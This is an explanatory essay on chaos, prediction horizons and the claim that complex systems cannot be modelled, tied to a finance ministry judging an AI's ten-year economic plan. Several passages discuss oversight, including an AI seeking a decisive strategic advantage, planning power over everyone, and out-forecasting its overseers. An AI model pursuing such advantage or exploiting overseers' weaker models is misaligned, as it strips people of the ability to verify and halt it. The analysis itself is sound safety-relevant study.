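# What limits on modelling complex systems mean for AI planning and human oversight

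## What it means for a system to resist modelling

The weather, economies and societies are hard to predict. This affects both what an AI could achieve by planning in such systems and whether the people responsible for the AI could tell beforehand what its plans would do. Some authors conclude that machines could never plan in an economy or a society, and so could never dominate one. Others agree that these systems are hard to predict but doubt that conclusion.

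Suppose a finance ministry asks an AI for a ten-year plan to raise the country's median income by a fifth. The AI returns a 400-page plan that includes a schedule of tax changes, two new ports, a retraining scheme starting in year two, an end to the fuel subsidy in year three, and yearly forecasts of wages, prices and employment. The ministry cannot test the plan first, because it has only one economy and can't run it for ten years and then start again. Officials can check the sums, ask whether the tax changes are lawful and compare the retraining scheme with earlier ones, but they cannot see in advance what the economy will be like in year ten.

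If nobody can forecast an economy ten years out, this may hamper both the AI that plans for it and the officials who must approve the plan. Most of the AI's figures would have little predictive value. The officials would have to forecast too, since approving the plan means judging that its results will be acceptable, and they probably have less time and poorer models than the AI had. Or perhaps neither side needs the ten-year forecast, because the AI means to revise the plan every spring and the officials only need to be sure that they can stop it. Who is hampered depends on what exactly is unpredictable about the economy, and why.

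People doubted ten-year forecasts long before AI. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote that the basis for estimating what a railway or a copper mine will earn ten years on "amounts to little and sometimes to nothing". Investors built railways anyway, and in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937) Keynes described how they make such decisions: they treat the present as a better guide to the future than past experience warrants, assume that existing prices correctly sum up what is to come, and copy one another. A ministry that approves a human economist's ten-year plan is presumably doing something similar. A fair assessment would therefore compare the AI's plan with other plans that nobody could test either.

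### The terms

An economy is a complex system, meaning one with many interacting parts whose overall behaviour is hard to derive from the parts. Scientists have not agreed on a stricter definition. Ladyman, Lambert and Wiesner, in *What Is a Complex System?*, reviewed the proposed definitions and argued that some of the usual criteria are neither necessary nor sufficient and others are too vague to use. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, place complex systems somewhere between a mechanical clock, which anyone can predict accurately, and a roll of the dice. Most accounts include feedback, which occurs throughout the ministry's plan. When the fuel subsidy ends, hauliers raise their prices, shops pass the increase on, unions ask for higher wages, and the wage forecast the plan relied on is out of date.

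Road traffic is a smaller example. Adding a road to a network can slow every driver down, a result known as Braess's paradox, even though each driver's behaviour is easy to understand. Xu and colleagues point out that engineers who understand the mechanism can find the roads that cause the slowdown and close them. The effect is therefore hard to derive, but not impossible.

A model is any simplified description from which somebody can work out how a system behaves. It may be a set of equations, a computer simulation, or even a table of average rainfall by month. Prediction, or forecasting, means stating in advance what the system will do, either as a single figure or as a spread of probabilities. Planning means choosing a course of action for its expected results. It also requires conditional forecasts, which state what will follow if a given event or action occurs, so that the planner can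 compare the results of different actions. The ministry's AI, for example, must estimate employment in year five both if the subsidy is removed and if it stays.

Control, in engineering, means keeping a running system close to a desired state by watching it and intervening. The AI would be controlling the economy if it adjusted tax rates as results came in. The ministry would be controlling the AI if it monitored the AI's work and could halt it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) uses the word for what the ministry does. It also distinguishes verification, which gives grounds for believing that a system meets its specification, from validation, which means checking whether the specification was what anybody needed. The ministry has to verify a plan as well as an AI, so verification here means establishing, before or during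 action, that the AI or its plan will stay within stated bounds, for instance that public debt never passes 80% of national income. Checking whether median income was the right target is part of validation. The overseer is the people and tools that decide whether the plan may go ahead.

The last term, decisive strategic advantage, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and means a lead large enough for one actor to impose its aims on all others. How large a lead is needed depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The term is relevant here because an AI seeking such an advantage would be carrying out a large plan in a complex system, against people who react to it.

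### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who calls the economy unpredictable may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The most sweeping claim is that nobody can model the system at all. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith defend a version of this for minds and societies. Keynes made a narrower claim about uncertainty. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, because the odds are known; life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather moderately so. But for the price of copper in twenty years' time, the prospect of a European war or the obsolescence of a new invention, he wrote that "we simply do not know", and that there is no scientific basis for any probability whatever. Anyone can write down a model of the copper market, but Keynes denied that anyone has grounds for attaching probabilities to its distant future. Such a model might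 still rule some things out, such as a plan that uses more copper than all the mines and scrapyards could supply.

A weaker claim is that nobody can forecast the system in detail beyond a prediction horizon, the point at which a forecast stops beating a simple baseline such as the historical average. For an outdoor wedding, a weather forecast is useful three days ahead. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, puts the limit at about ten days, after which a simulation of the atmosphere does worse than the historical averages for the same place. The cause is chaos, behaviour in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. People can still model a system that has a horizon, and meteorologists have excellent models of the atmosphere. If economies have horizons too, forecasts for the early years of the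 ministry's plan might be reliable while those for the late years are not.

Another claim is that forecasters can predict a system's statistics but not its path. Laplace (1814), in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, reported hearing that the number of letters the Paris post office threw aside for defective addresses hardly changed from year to year. No clerk could have predicted which letters they would be. Social media shows the same pattern with better data. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier model, by Bakshy and colleagues, of how widely a Twitter post would spread. On average its predictions closely matched the real numbers, with an $R^2$ of about 0.98 (where 1 is a perfect fit), but it explained only about a third of the variation for individual posts.

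How far a planner can rely on good statistics depends on whether they stay stable. Heninger and Johnson warn that in some chaotic systems the statistics change unpredictably. For example, the post office's count of dead letters was steady in 1814, but nobody could have used it to forecast the count after e-mail arrived. Planners also face the problem that a country lives through one decade, not the average of many possible decades. A quantity is called non-ergodic when the two differ.

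The remaining claim is that people can forecast the system but not steer it. The standard example is a comet, because astronomers can predict when it will return but cannot change the date. Martin and colleagues give a more everyday example. A film's opening weekend is a very good guide to its total takings, but the forecast only says that a film already succeeding will continue to succeed, which doesn't help a studio decide what film to make. In the ministry's plan, the number of people reaching retirement age in year ten may be the most reliable figure, but no policy in the plan can do much to change it.

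People can also sometimes partly control a system that they can't forecast far ahead. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives the example of the weather, which people can partly control by seeding clouds, despite the ten-day limit on forecasting it. Whoever does the seeding has to adjust it daily as new uncertainties grow. So how well people can forecast a system doesn't settle whether they can push it in a chosen direction, even when there is a proof that nobody can forecast it far ahead.

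Optimists and pessimists have benefited about equally from confusion among these claims. Martin and colleagues complain that advocates of new methods cite success on easy problems, such as predicting the number of flu cases in a city some days ahead, as though it showed that the methods would work on hard ones, such as predicting the next pandemic months ahead. They think it is just as misleading to conclude from the failure to foresee financial crises and revolutions that predictive models are useless in general.

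### Where a limit comes from

A forecast can fail because the forecaster lacks data, because they lack the computing power or skill to use it, or because of the system itself. AI Impacts compares three games that illustrate the differences. In tic-tac-toe, there is nothing left to improve, since most people learn as children how to force a draw. In chess, both players see the whole board, so no data is missing, but the best programs have beaten the best humans since 1997 because they calculate better. In pinball, neither a human nor a machine can plan the next shot once the ball has bounced more than a few times, because its motion is chaotic. A machine could still win at pinball by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table, but not by foresight.

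Only limits like the one in pinball apply to every possible intelligence. Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could analyse them all, and he wrote that nothing would be uncertain to it. Heninger and Johnson reply that no physical being could be in that position. Instruments have finite precision, quantum mechanics sets a minimum uncertainty, and in a chaotic system even atomic-scale uncertainty eventually grows large enough to see. This suggests testing whether a limit lies in the system by asking whether it would remain for a forecaster with every measurement that physics allows and unlimited computing power.

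Martin and colleagues put a number on the idea. Let $S$ be how successful something turns out to be and $Q$ everything relevant that one could know about it beforehand. Then

$$F = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(S \mid Q)]}{\mathrm{Var}(S)} = 1 - R^2$$

is the share of the variation in outcomes that is left over once $Q$ is known. For the comet $F$ is close to 0, for roulette close to 1. No forecaster, however clever, can reach an $R^2$ above $1 - F$.

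The trouble is that nobody observes $F$. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, split the gap between a forecast and the truth into parts, roughly as follows:

$$y_{\text{true}} = y_{\text{pred}} + \text{model error} + \text{errors in measuring outcomes} + \text{errors in measuring inputs} + \varepsilon$$

Better methods and better data can shrink every term on the right except $\varepsilon$, the inherent randomness. But a forecaster who turns out to be wrong sees only the total error. Yan and Rahal conclude that one can never know that all the reducible error has gone, and that "unpredictable" should always be qualified by "with this information". They add that $\varepsilon$ depends on the question. Predicting how a person will vote is easier for the next election than for three elections on, and predicting whether somebody will have a child is a different task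 from predicting when. A planner with some choice over which questions its plan depends on can favour those with less inherent randomness.

More data doesn't easily solve the problem either. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) distinguishes between adding cases and adding facts about each case. More cases help a model learn but leave the irreducible error unchanged. More facts about each case can lower that error, but the number of possible combinations of facts grows so fast that the model may learn less about each one. This is a serious problem for the finance ministry, which can always collect more facts about its economy but can't create more economies to learn from.

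Yan and Rahal's caution applies less where there is a proof that a system is chaotic. Heninger and Johnson are right that such a proof permanently rules out some forecasts, whatever data is collected later. These proofs exist for simple systems and for many fluids. AI Impacts acknowledges that they are hard to obtain for systems with very many variables, and says only that markets are likely to be chaotic to some extent. A long record of bad economic forecasts therefore doesn't establish why they failed. Some of the error may be inherent in the economy, and some may disappear with better tax records and more computing power.

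The ministry has a practical reason to care whether a limit comes from the system itself or from missing data or computing power, because the second kind may not affect the AI and the officials equally. An AI with a data centre and access to every company's accounts may be able to forecast things that the officials reading its plan cannot. A limit in the system stops both from forecasting, though they may still be able to do other things. We therefore need to ask how each source of unpredictability affects a planner that wants to bring about a distant result, and how it affects an overseer who has to decide, before the result is known, whether the planner may go ahead.

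## The claim that complex systems cannot be modelled

The most sweeping of the four claims is that nobody can model a complex system at all. Its best-known defenders, the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022, that nobody will build a machine with human-level intelligence, because intelligence belongs to a complex system and mathematics cannot capture such systems. If they are right, the finance ministry's AI will never plan for an economy as well as a competent official can, and nobody needs to fear that an AI will plan a takeover of the economy.

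### The argument step by step

By artificial general intelligence (AGI), they mean a machine at least as intelligent as a human being, or one that copes with the problems of the human world about as well. Slightly simplified, their argument runs:

1. To build AGI, engineers would have to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, because no other method would work.
2. To emulate a system, they would need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
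3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. Therefore nobody can build AGI.

The claim in the book's title also depends on there being no "Singularity", a point some people expect after which AI improves itself beyond anyone's control. Landgrebe and Smith argue that an AI would first have to engineer a machine more intelligent than itself and, in the early stages, persuade people to help it reach a series of very complicated goals. Only an AGI could do that, so if AGI is impossible, the Singularity is too.

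Landgrebe and Smith don't think faster computers would help. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), an essay restating their argument, they explain that computers run algorithms and algorithms implement mathematical models, so without an adequate model no amount of computing will reproduce a system's behaviour. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics. Some physicists and philosophers conclude from this that a quantum computer could in principle simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that someone would first have to specify the state of roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles and of the environment with which the brain exchanges energy and information, and that nobody could measure all of this.

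The book mainly uses "impossible" to mean ruled out by mathematics, which it distinguishes from what would break the laws of physics and what today's technology cannot do. One of its examples is the halting problem, which shows that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop. The book also compares AGI to a perpetual motion machine, and says that engineers will never build a machine that matches even a crow's general intelligence.

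Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept the core argument in the second edition and added a chapter on the limits of physics. They also extended the argument to large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and to practical know-how, which they think AI researchers have ignored.

### What each property would block

The whole argument depends on step 3, which the book supports with seven properties of complex systems. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, examines each one. The properties are obstacles to different things, and few would prevent all modelling.

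A complex system gains and loses parts over time. Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, explain that any model has a fixed list of variables, which define its phase space (the set of all states the system could be in). When a new kind of part appears, the model has no variable for it. For example, a model of fuel demand from before electric cars has no variable for charging stations. So no model can stay valid for the ministry's full ten years without revision. Economists could still revise the model every spring, but often only after an unexpected change had already happened.

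How the parts interact also depends on what they are. In Newton's mechanics, mass and velocity are enough to describe how bodies interact, whereas proteins in a cell have many different roles and can change them. Companies can also change roles, as when a carmaker starts lending money to its customers. A short list of universal laws is therefore not enough, and the modeller needs far more data.

"Force overlay" means that all four basic physical forces act in the system together. This would stop anyone from deriving the system's behaviour from physics, but nobody forecasts wages that way. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2024) uses an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, in which a balloonist does not need to know the mechanics of each atom of gas in the balloon.

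A driven system has a steady supply of energy, so it doesn't generally settle into equilibrium. This rules out methods that calculate a resting state and ignore the path to it, but not step-by-step simulation, which is how meteorologists model an atmosphere driven by sunlight. Context-dependence means that a system behaves differently in different surroundings, like a housefly that becomes erratic when caught behind a window pane. A model that works in one setting may therefore fail in another. What happened when a country ended its fuel subsidy during a boom may be a poor guide to ending one during a war. Chaos prevents detailed forecasts beyond some time horizon.

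The remaining property, non-ergodicity, the gap between one history and the average of many, does most of the work in the 2026 essay. Landgrebe and Smith connect this to how machines learn. A learning system looks for a function $f$ that makes few errors on $n$ training examples, so it minimises

$$\hat{R}_n(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

where $\ell$ measures the size of each error. What its user wants is a small error on future cases, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$. The first quantity is a good guide to the second only if the training examples and the future cases come from the same probability distribution. In a complex system, they argue, the distribution keeps changing, so excellent results in training guarantee nothing about later performance.

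That is correct about guarantees, but a system without a guarantee may still work. The essay also confuses non-ergodic processes with processes whose rules change. Suppose somebody picks one of two coins at random, one fair and one badly bent, and then tosses it forever. The process is non-ergodic because the long-run share of heads depends on which coin they picked. It is still very easy to model, since after enough tosses anyone could tell which coin it was. Learning systems have trouble when the rules that generate the data change, which need not happen in a non-ergodic process. The rules of an economy do change, so the ministry has reason to worry, but how much it should worry depends on how much they change.

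### The replies

Rapaport objects that the book lacks the proof its conclusion needs. Knowing of no method for modelling complex systems does not prove that there can be none. Mathematicians proved that the halting problem is unsolvable by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that a solution exists. Landgrebe and Smith instead survey existing methods, find that each falls short, and say that a solution would take discoveries even more far-reaching than the calculus. They add that Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined the calculus either. He also notes that the complex-systems textbook they rely on rejects the idea that such systems are incomprehensible and calls them "algorithmic". Landgrebe and Smith answer that the textbook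 is referring to processes that run in nature, which people cannot write down as laws.

The 2026 essay strengthens Rapaport's objection. Landgrebe and Smith now say explicitly that their claim is that nobody can obtain a model of a complex system's dynamics, not that the dynamics would be uncomputable once known. They also do not think the human mind can create the mathematics required, whereas the book had said that the obstacle was not a shortcoming of human brains. Their claim about what mathematicians will never invent may be true, but it is a forecast, and it is less certain than the proof that the halting problem is undecidable.

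Rapaport's other main objection is that AGI wouldn't need a complete model. People act on partial models all the time, and a self-driving car only needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. Landgrebe and Smith deny that they ever asked for perfection. They say their point is that mathematics cannot model even a foraging parrot that masters a new situation without trial and error. But in *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they had already granted that machines can partially emulate complex systems, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. So the disagreement is about how good partial models can get, which the seven properties don't settle.

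Simon separates two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first is that nobody can build AGI because nobody can emulate the brain. The second is that the world is full of complex systems, which people cope with but a machine could cope with only by modelling them adequately. The second argument matters more to the finance ministry, whose AI has to deal with an economy but doesn't have to resemble a brain.

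Simon doubts that people cope as well as the argument requires. Nobody copes very well with a hurricane or a stock market crash, and the best tools people have for hurricanes are flawed computer models. If flawed models are enough for coping, a machine can use them too, and if they aren't, people don't cope either. The two authors agree that the argument Simon sets out is flawed but say that it isn't theirs. The 2021 paper comes close to it, though, because it maintains that an artificial agent would have to cope with an environment of interacting complex systems and that nobody can model such an environment. In the 2026 essay they also say that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". If a brain can do this without a mathematical model of what it faces, it is unclear why a machine would need one. A computer does run on mathematics, but the rule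 it follows need not model what it is dealing with, just as a thermostat can keep a house warm without a model of the weather.

Simon points out that copying one particular system, such as a person's brain, is harder than building another of the same kind. Meteorologists can't predict to the minute when a given hurricane will reach land, but they can simulate storms that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, an AGI wouldn't have to be a copy of anyone. In Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous reader of the blog adds that the brain does much more than produce intelligence, and that nobody knows how much of it engineers would have to emulate. The reviewer also notes, in Landgrebe and Smith's favour, that biologists have mapped every connection among a roundworm's 302 neurons and still can't model its behaviour.

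The roundworm is strong evidence that emulating brains is hard, but that matters less if step 1 is false and there are other ways to build a capable machine. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who observed that people can fly even though they still don't understand feathers. Similarly, engineers built language models without a working model of the brain. The authors reply that these systems understand nothing and merely compute the most likely continuation of a text. That may be a good reason not to call them intelligent, but it doesn't help the ministry much, because a plan can work even if the machine that wrote it didn't understand it.

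### What AI had done by late 2026

In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith started from the premise that human behaviour in dialogue cannot be modelled mathematically. In 2021 they wrote that chatbots still couldn't smoothly book a room or a flight, and that a machine able to converse spontaneously over a longer period was out of reach. In 2023 the Astral Codex Ten reviewer judged that language models had mastered syntax and were making progress on meaning.

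Driving is closer to what a planner faces, because it takes place among people who do unexpected things. The 2021 paper by Landgrebe and Smith uses the example of a self-driving car in dense traffic in downtown San Francisco. A flock of birds might fly low over the road just as a child runs out after a ball, a combination absent from the training data. In June 2024, Waymo opened its driverless taxi service in that city to the general public. The taxis operate without a complete model of the city, using partial models and remote staff who can advise them when they get stuck.

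The 2026 essay, dated 9 October, makes a prediction that soon failed. Landgrebe and Smith expect proper tests to show that machines can't cope with sequences of text absent from their training material. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had found, with Anthropic's AI model Claude, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Nobody had proved the conjecture before, so Claude can't have found the proof in its training data. The proof is about 17 million lines of code, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed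 every step with several proof-checking programs.

Landgrebe and Smith could fairly respond that mathematics has fixed rules, like Go, which their book accepts that machines can win, whereas an economy does not. Results on fluid flow are closer to their subject, because Landgrebe and Smith treat turbulence as one of the simplest complex systems and say that mathematicians have given up hope of understanding it. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result in November. Neither result predicts where an eddy in a river will go next, but they make it harder to be confident that the mathematics of complex systems has stopped advancing.

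Landgrebe and Smith distrust this kind of evidence because so much of it has come from test scores. They cite OpenAI's decision in February 2026 to stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions, presumably because they had seen them in training. On a newer test with unpublished code, leading models first scored about 23%, against more than 70% on the old one. The leaked solutions are a good reason to discount the old scores. But some of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct answers, which would have lowered the models' scores. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer test is also harder, and that bad benchmarks don't prove AGI impossible. Doubts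 about benchmarks also don't apply to evidence that doesn't depend on them, such as a machine-checked proof or a taxi that reaches its destination.

These achievements are evidence against the claim that machines cannot handle anything new or act in an open environment. However, none of them involved planning an economy, and they do not show how far such abilities extend.

### The graded claim

A more modest claim still holds. Models tend to become less accurate as they predict further ahead, as situations become more novel, and as more agents react to one another. In the 2021 paper, Landgrebe and Smith write that a model becomes less accurate the more reality departs from the variables it was defined for, that the errors grow over time, and that interacting complex systems keep creating unexpected situations. Simon, who rejects their conclusion, considers it beyond dispute that more chaos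 and faster change make good approximations harder to find.

The claim needs some qualification. A large number of people can make a forecast easier if they act independently, which is why the Paris post office's count of undeliverable letters was so steady. The difficulty comes from people responding to each other, as depositors do in a bank run. A long forecast horizon is less of a problem for quantities that change slowly, such as the number of people who will reach retirement age in ten years.

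The parts of the ministry's plan differ widely by this standard. The retraining scheme starts in year two, resembles earlier schemes and involves relatively few people, so a partial model may predict its effects quite well. The forecast of wages in year ten depends on tax changes, new ports and the end of a subsidy, a combination that perhaps no country has tried. It also depends on how millions of workers and employers respond to these changes and to each other. A plan to gain power over everyone else would be harder still to forecast, because nobody has ever carried one out and the people reacting to it would be trying to make it fail.

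The officials who check the plan also have to forecast how millions of people will behave over ten years. But the plan's novelty may not affect them and the AI equally, because novelty depends on what the forecaster has seen before. Less of the plan will be unfamiliar to an AI that has studied every subsidy reform of the past century than to officials who remember only two. So the plan may be too unfamiliar for the officials' models to be useful, while the AI's models still are.

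The officials also have to predict the AI. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer suggests reading the book as an argument not against AI itself but against AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. People often build things they don't understand, and on this reading intelligent machines will always be too complex for formal guarantees of safety. Simon thinks that neural networks show several of the seven properties, especially during training. Landgrebe and Smith say that a neural network is only an algorithm, but they grant that such algorithms are so large, with 175 billion parameters in one case, that attempts to explain them must often fail. Proving that intelligent machines will always be too complex for guarantees is as hard as proving that AGI will never exist, but the officials do have reason to trust their tests less as the AI's work moves further from the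 test conditions.

Landgrebe and Smith don't say how quickly any of this happens. If the forecasts took fifty years to become useless, the ministry could approve its plan with few changes, but if they took two, most of the 400 pages would be guesswork.

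## How small errors grow and where forecasts end

Chaotic systems are the easiest case for working out how soon a forecast becomes useless, because their errors grow in a regular way. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across this growth by accident in the early 1960s, when he restarted a computer simulation of the weather with numbers from a printout. Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years* recounts that the printout showed .506 where the computer had used .506127, a rounding error of about one part in 4,000, and that the new forecast was dramatically different. Lorenz couldn't yet tell how far ahead anyone could forecast the real weather. "Conceivably it could be a few days or a few centuries," he wrote in 1963.

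### The horizon formula

Suppose a forecaster's measurement of the present is off by a small amount $\delta$. In a chaotic system the error grows exponentially, so after a time $t$ it is about

$$E(t) = \delta e^{\lambda t}$$

where $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. The forecast is ruined once the error reaches some size $\Delta$, for example the distance between a storm hitting a city and missing it. If that happens at time $T$, then $\delta e^{\lambda T} = \Delta$. Dividing by $\delta$, taking the natural logarithm and dividing by $\lambda$ gives the prediction horizon:

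$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

Because the forecast horizon grows only logarithmically with measurement precision, better instruments extend it very little. If errors double every day, $\lambda$ is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 per day, and a forecaster whose initial error is a thousandth of the size that makes a forecast useless can see about ten days ahead. Instruments twice as good add one day. Reaching twenty days takes instruments a thousand times as good, and reaching thirty takes another factor of a thousand. Brisch and Kantz (2019), in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, note that in principle the horizon has no upper limit, since $T$ keeps growing as $\delta$ shrinks towards zero. In practice, the precision needed for each extra day becomes unachievable.

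Accepting a larger error $\Delta$ extends the horizon as little as measuring better does, because both errors are inside the same logarithm. Lowering the growth rate $\lambda$ helps far more, since halving it doubles the horizon however good the instruments are. A forecaster can't change the atmosphere's $\lambda$, but can sometimes choose to forecast something whose errors grow more slowly, such as the average temperature of a region instead of the wind in one street.

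The formula is approximate because errors stop growing exponentially once they become large. Also, $\lambda$ is an average, so some starting states allow longer forecasts than others.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) analyzes a simplified pinball table. Three disks, each with a radius $R$ of 2 cm, stand at the corners of a triangle with gaps $L$ of 5 cm between them. The ball loses no energy, and the player wants to keep it bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

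Picture two balls travelling towards a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance $db$ apart. Because the disk is round, they hit it at points where its surface faces in slightly different directions. A ball that strikes at an angle $\theta$ was travelling at a distance $b = R\sin\theta$ from the line through the disk's centre, so $db = R\cos\theta\,d\theta$. The bounce changes its direction by $2\theta$, and the two paths therefore separate at an angle of $2\,d\theta$. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

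$$2L\,d\theta = \frac{2L}{R\cos\theta}\,db \;\geq\; \frac{2L}{R}\,db = 5\,db$$

Every bounce multiplies the error by at least five, so the Lyapunov exponent is at least $\ln 5$, or about 1.6 per bounce. An error the width of an atom ($10^{-10}$ m) grows to at least 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the player can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk.

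A player who can aim to within 0.1 mm gets about 3.4 bounces. Aiming a million times more precisely, to within an atom's width, adds only about 8.6.

| Error in aim | Bounces until the error reaches 2.4 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 2.0 |
| 0.1 mm | 3.4 |
| 0.001 mm | 6.3 |
| $10^{-10}$ m (an atom) | 12.0 |
| $10^{-17}$ m | 22.0 |

Heninger argues that no intelligence could get more than 12 bounces, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out aiming more finely than an atom's width. This overstates the quantum limit. The principle allows finer aim for heavier objects, and a rough calculation puts the limit nearer $10^{-17}$ m for an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre per second. An atom's width is still a sensible practical limit, since the disks are made of jostling atoms. But even at the quantum limit, with aim ten million times finer, the player would get only about 22 bounces, so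 Heninger's main point holds up well.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI that has better data than the people checking it. If its measurements are a million times finer than theirs, it can follow the pinball for 8.6 more bounces. In a chaotic system, a given improvement in measurement extends the forecast by a fixed and usually small amount.

### When better measurement buys almost nothing

In 1969 Lorenz argued that the weather is harder to predict than a pinball table, which has only one kind of motion. The atmosphere's motions range from pressure systems thousands of kilometres across down to gusts and eddies. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) reports Lorenz's observation that errors in the position and strength of a low-pressure system double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside the system double faster, and errors in the eddies inside those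 clouds double faster still. Errors in the small motions then spread to the larger ones.

Palmer, a climate physicist at Oxford, explains the consequence with an idealised weather model. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 km wide in the best global ones, and treat the air in each box as uniform. Suppose that observations are perfect, that the boxes are the only source of error, and that the model can forecast low-pressure systems seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes would make the model more accurate, but the remaining errors would then be in smaller motions, where they grow twice as fast. The improvement adds only three and a half days. Halving the boxes again adds half as much, and so on:

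$$7 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots\right) = 14 \text{ days}$$

The forecast never reaches past day 14, however small the grid boxes become. In pinball, every tenfold improvement in aim lets a player predict another 1.4 bounces, so a player with unlimited precision could predict the ball's path forever. In Lorenz's many-scale atmosphere, each improvement extends the forecast by less than the one before, and the extensions add up to a finite time. Palmer calls this limit "the real butterfly effect" and points out that it is absent from the three equations Lorenz published in 1963, which made chaos famous.

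Brisch and Kantz put the difference into a formula. Instead of a constant $\lambda$, they let the growth rate rise as the error gets smaller, as $aE^{-\beta}$ with $a$ and $\beta$ both positive. The error then obeys $dE/dt = aE^{1-\beta}$, and solving for the time it takes to grow from $\delta$ to $\Delta$ gives

$$T = \frac{\Delta^{\beta} - \delta^{\beta}}{a\beta} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\Delta^{\beta}}{a\beta} \quad \text{as } \delta \to 0$$

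Brisch and Kantz fitted this curve to the errors of an American weather model and obtained $a = 0.1$ per day and $\beta = 0.63$, which puts the limit at 15 to 16 days. Cutting the initial error from 10% of its maximum to 1% extends the forecast by almost three days. Cutting it from 1% to 0.1% adds about 16 hours, and removing the rest adds about five hours. They read their data points off a chart that other researchers had published, so the exact figures aren't very reliable, but the diminishing returns don't depend on them.

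It is less clear whether this limit is strictly absolute. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the equations of fluid flow imply it, and linked the question to the Navier-Stokes problem. OpenAI's solution to that problem doesn't by itself establish how many days ahead meteorologists can forecast. Air's viscosity also smooths out the smallest eddies, so forecasters who could measure air movements below that size would again make logarithmic gains. But that would take sensors a millimetre or so apart throughout the atmosphere, so forecasters can treat the limit as absolute if Lorenz was right about how small errors spread.

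### Doubts about the two weeks

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the idea of a two-week limit on detailed weather forecasts to a 1966 report on an early computer model of the atmosphere, in which errors doubled every five days. People often credit Lorenz with the limit, but Science News gives his own 1969 estimate as about three weeks. Later estimates range from about two weeks to more than 20 days in the tropics.

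The horizon also depends on what is being forecast. *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (Kieu, 2024) explains that the two-week figure refers to the large pressure patterns about five kilometres up. The limit is one or two days for local rainfall and one to three days for the strength of a hurricane that has already peaked.

Some researchers doubt that the smallest errors matter much in practice. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined simulations of two winter storms and found that the initial errors were greatest at the largest scales, which suggests that forecasts of medium-sized weather often fail because forecasters have the broad pattern slightly wrong. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* supports this with a simplified model of the atmosphere that has large and small motions. When the initial errors were as large as they usually are in real forecasts,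 the horizon for the large motions didn't depend on the Lyapunov exponent, which only describes how tiny errors grow. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) found that interactions among many scales can make large motions more predictable. That result comes from a two-dimensional fluid, whereas the atmosphere is three-dimensional, but Lorenz's 1969 model was also two-dimensional.

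The most direct challenge is Vonich and Hakim's own experiment with GraphCast, Google's AI weather model. Traditional models calculate the weather from the equations of physics, whereas GraphCast is a neural network trained on decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. Forecasters run it repeatedly to look further ahead. Vonich and Hakim started it twice a day throughout 2020, or 732 times. For each start, they compared the forecast with the weather that followed, worked backwards through the network to find which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, made those changes and repeated the process many times.

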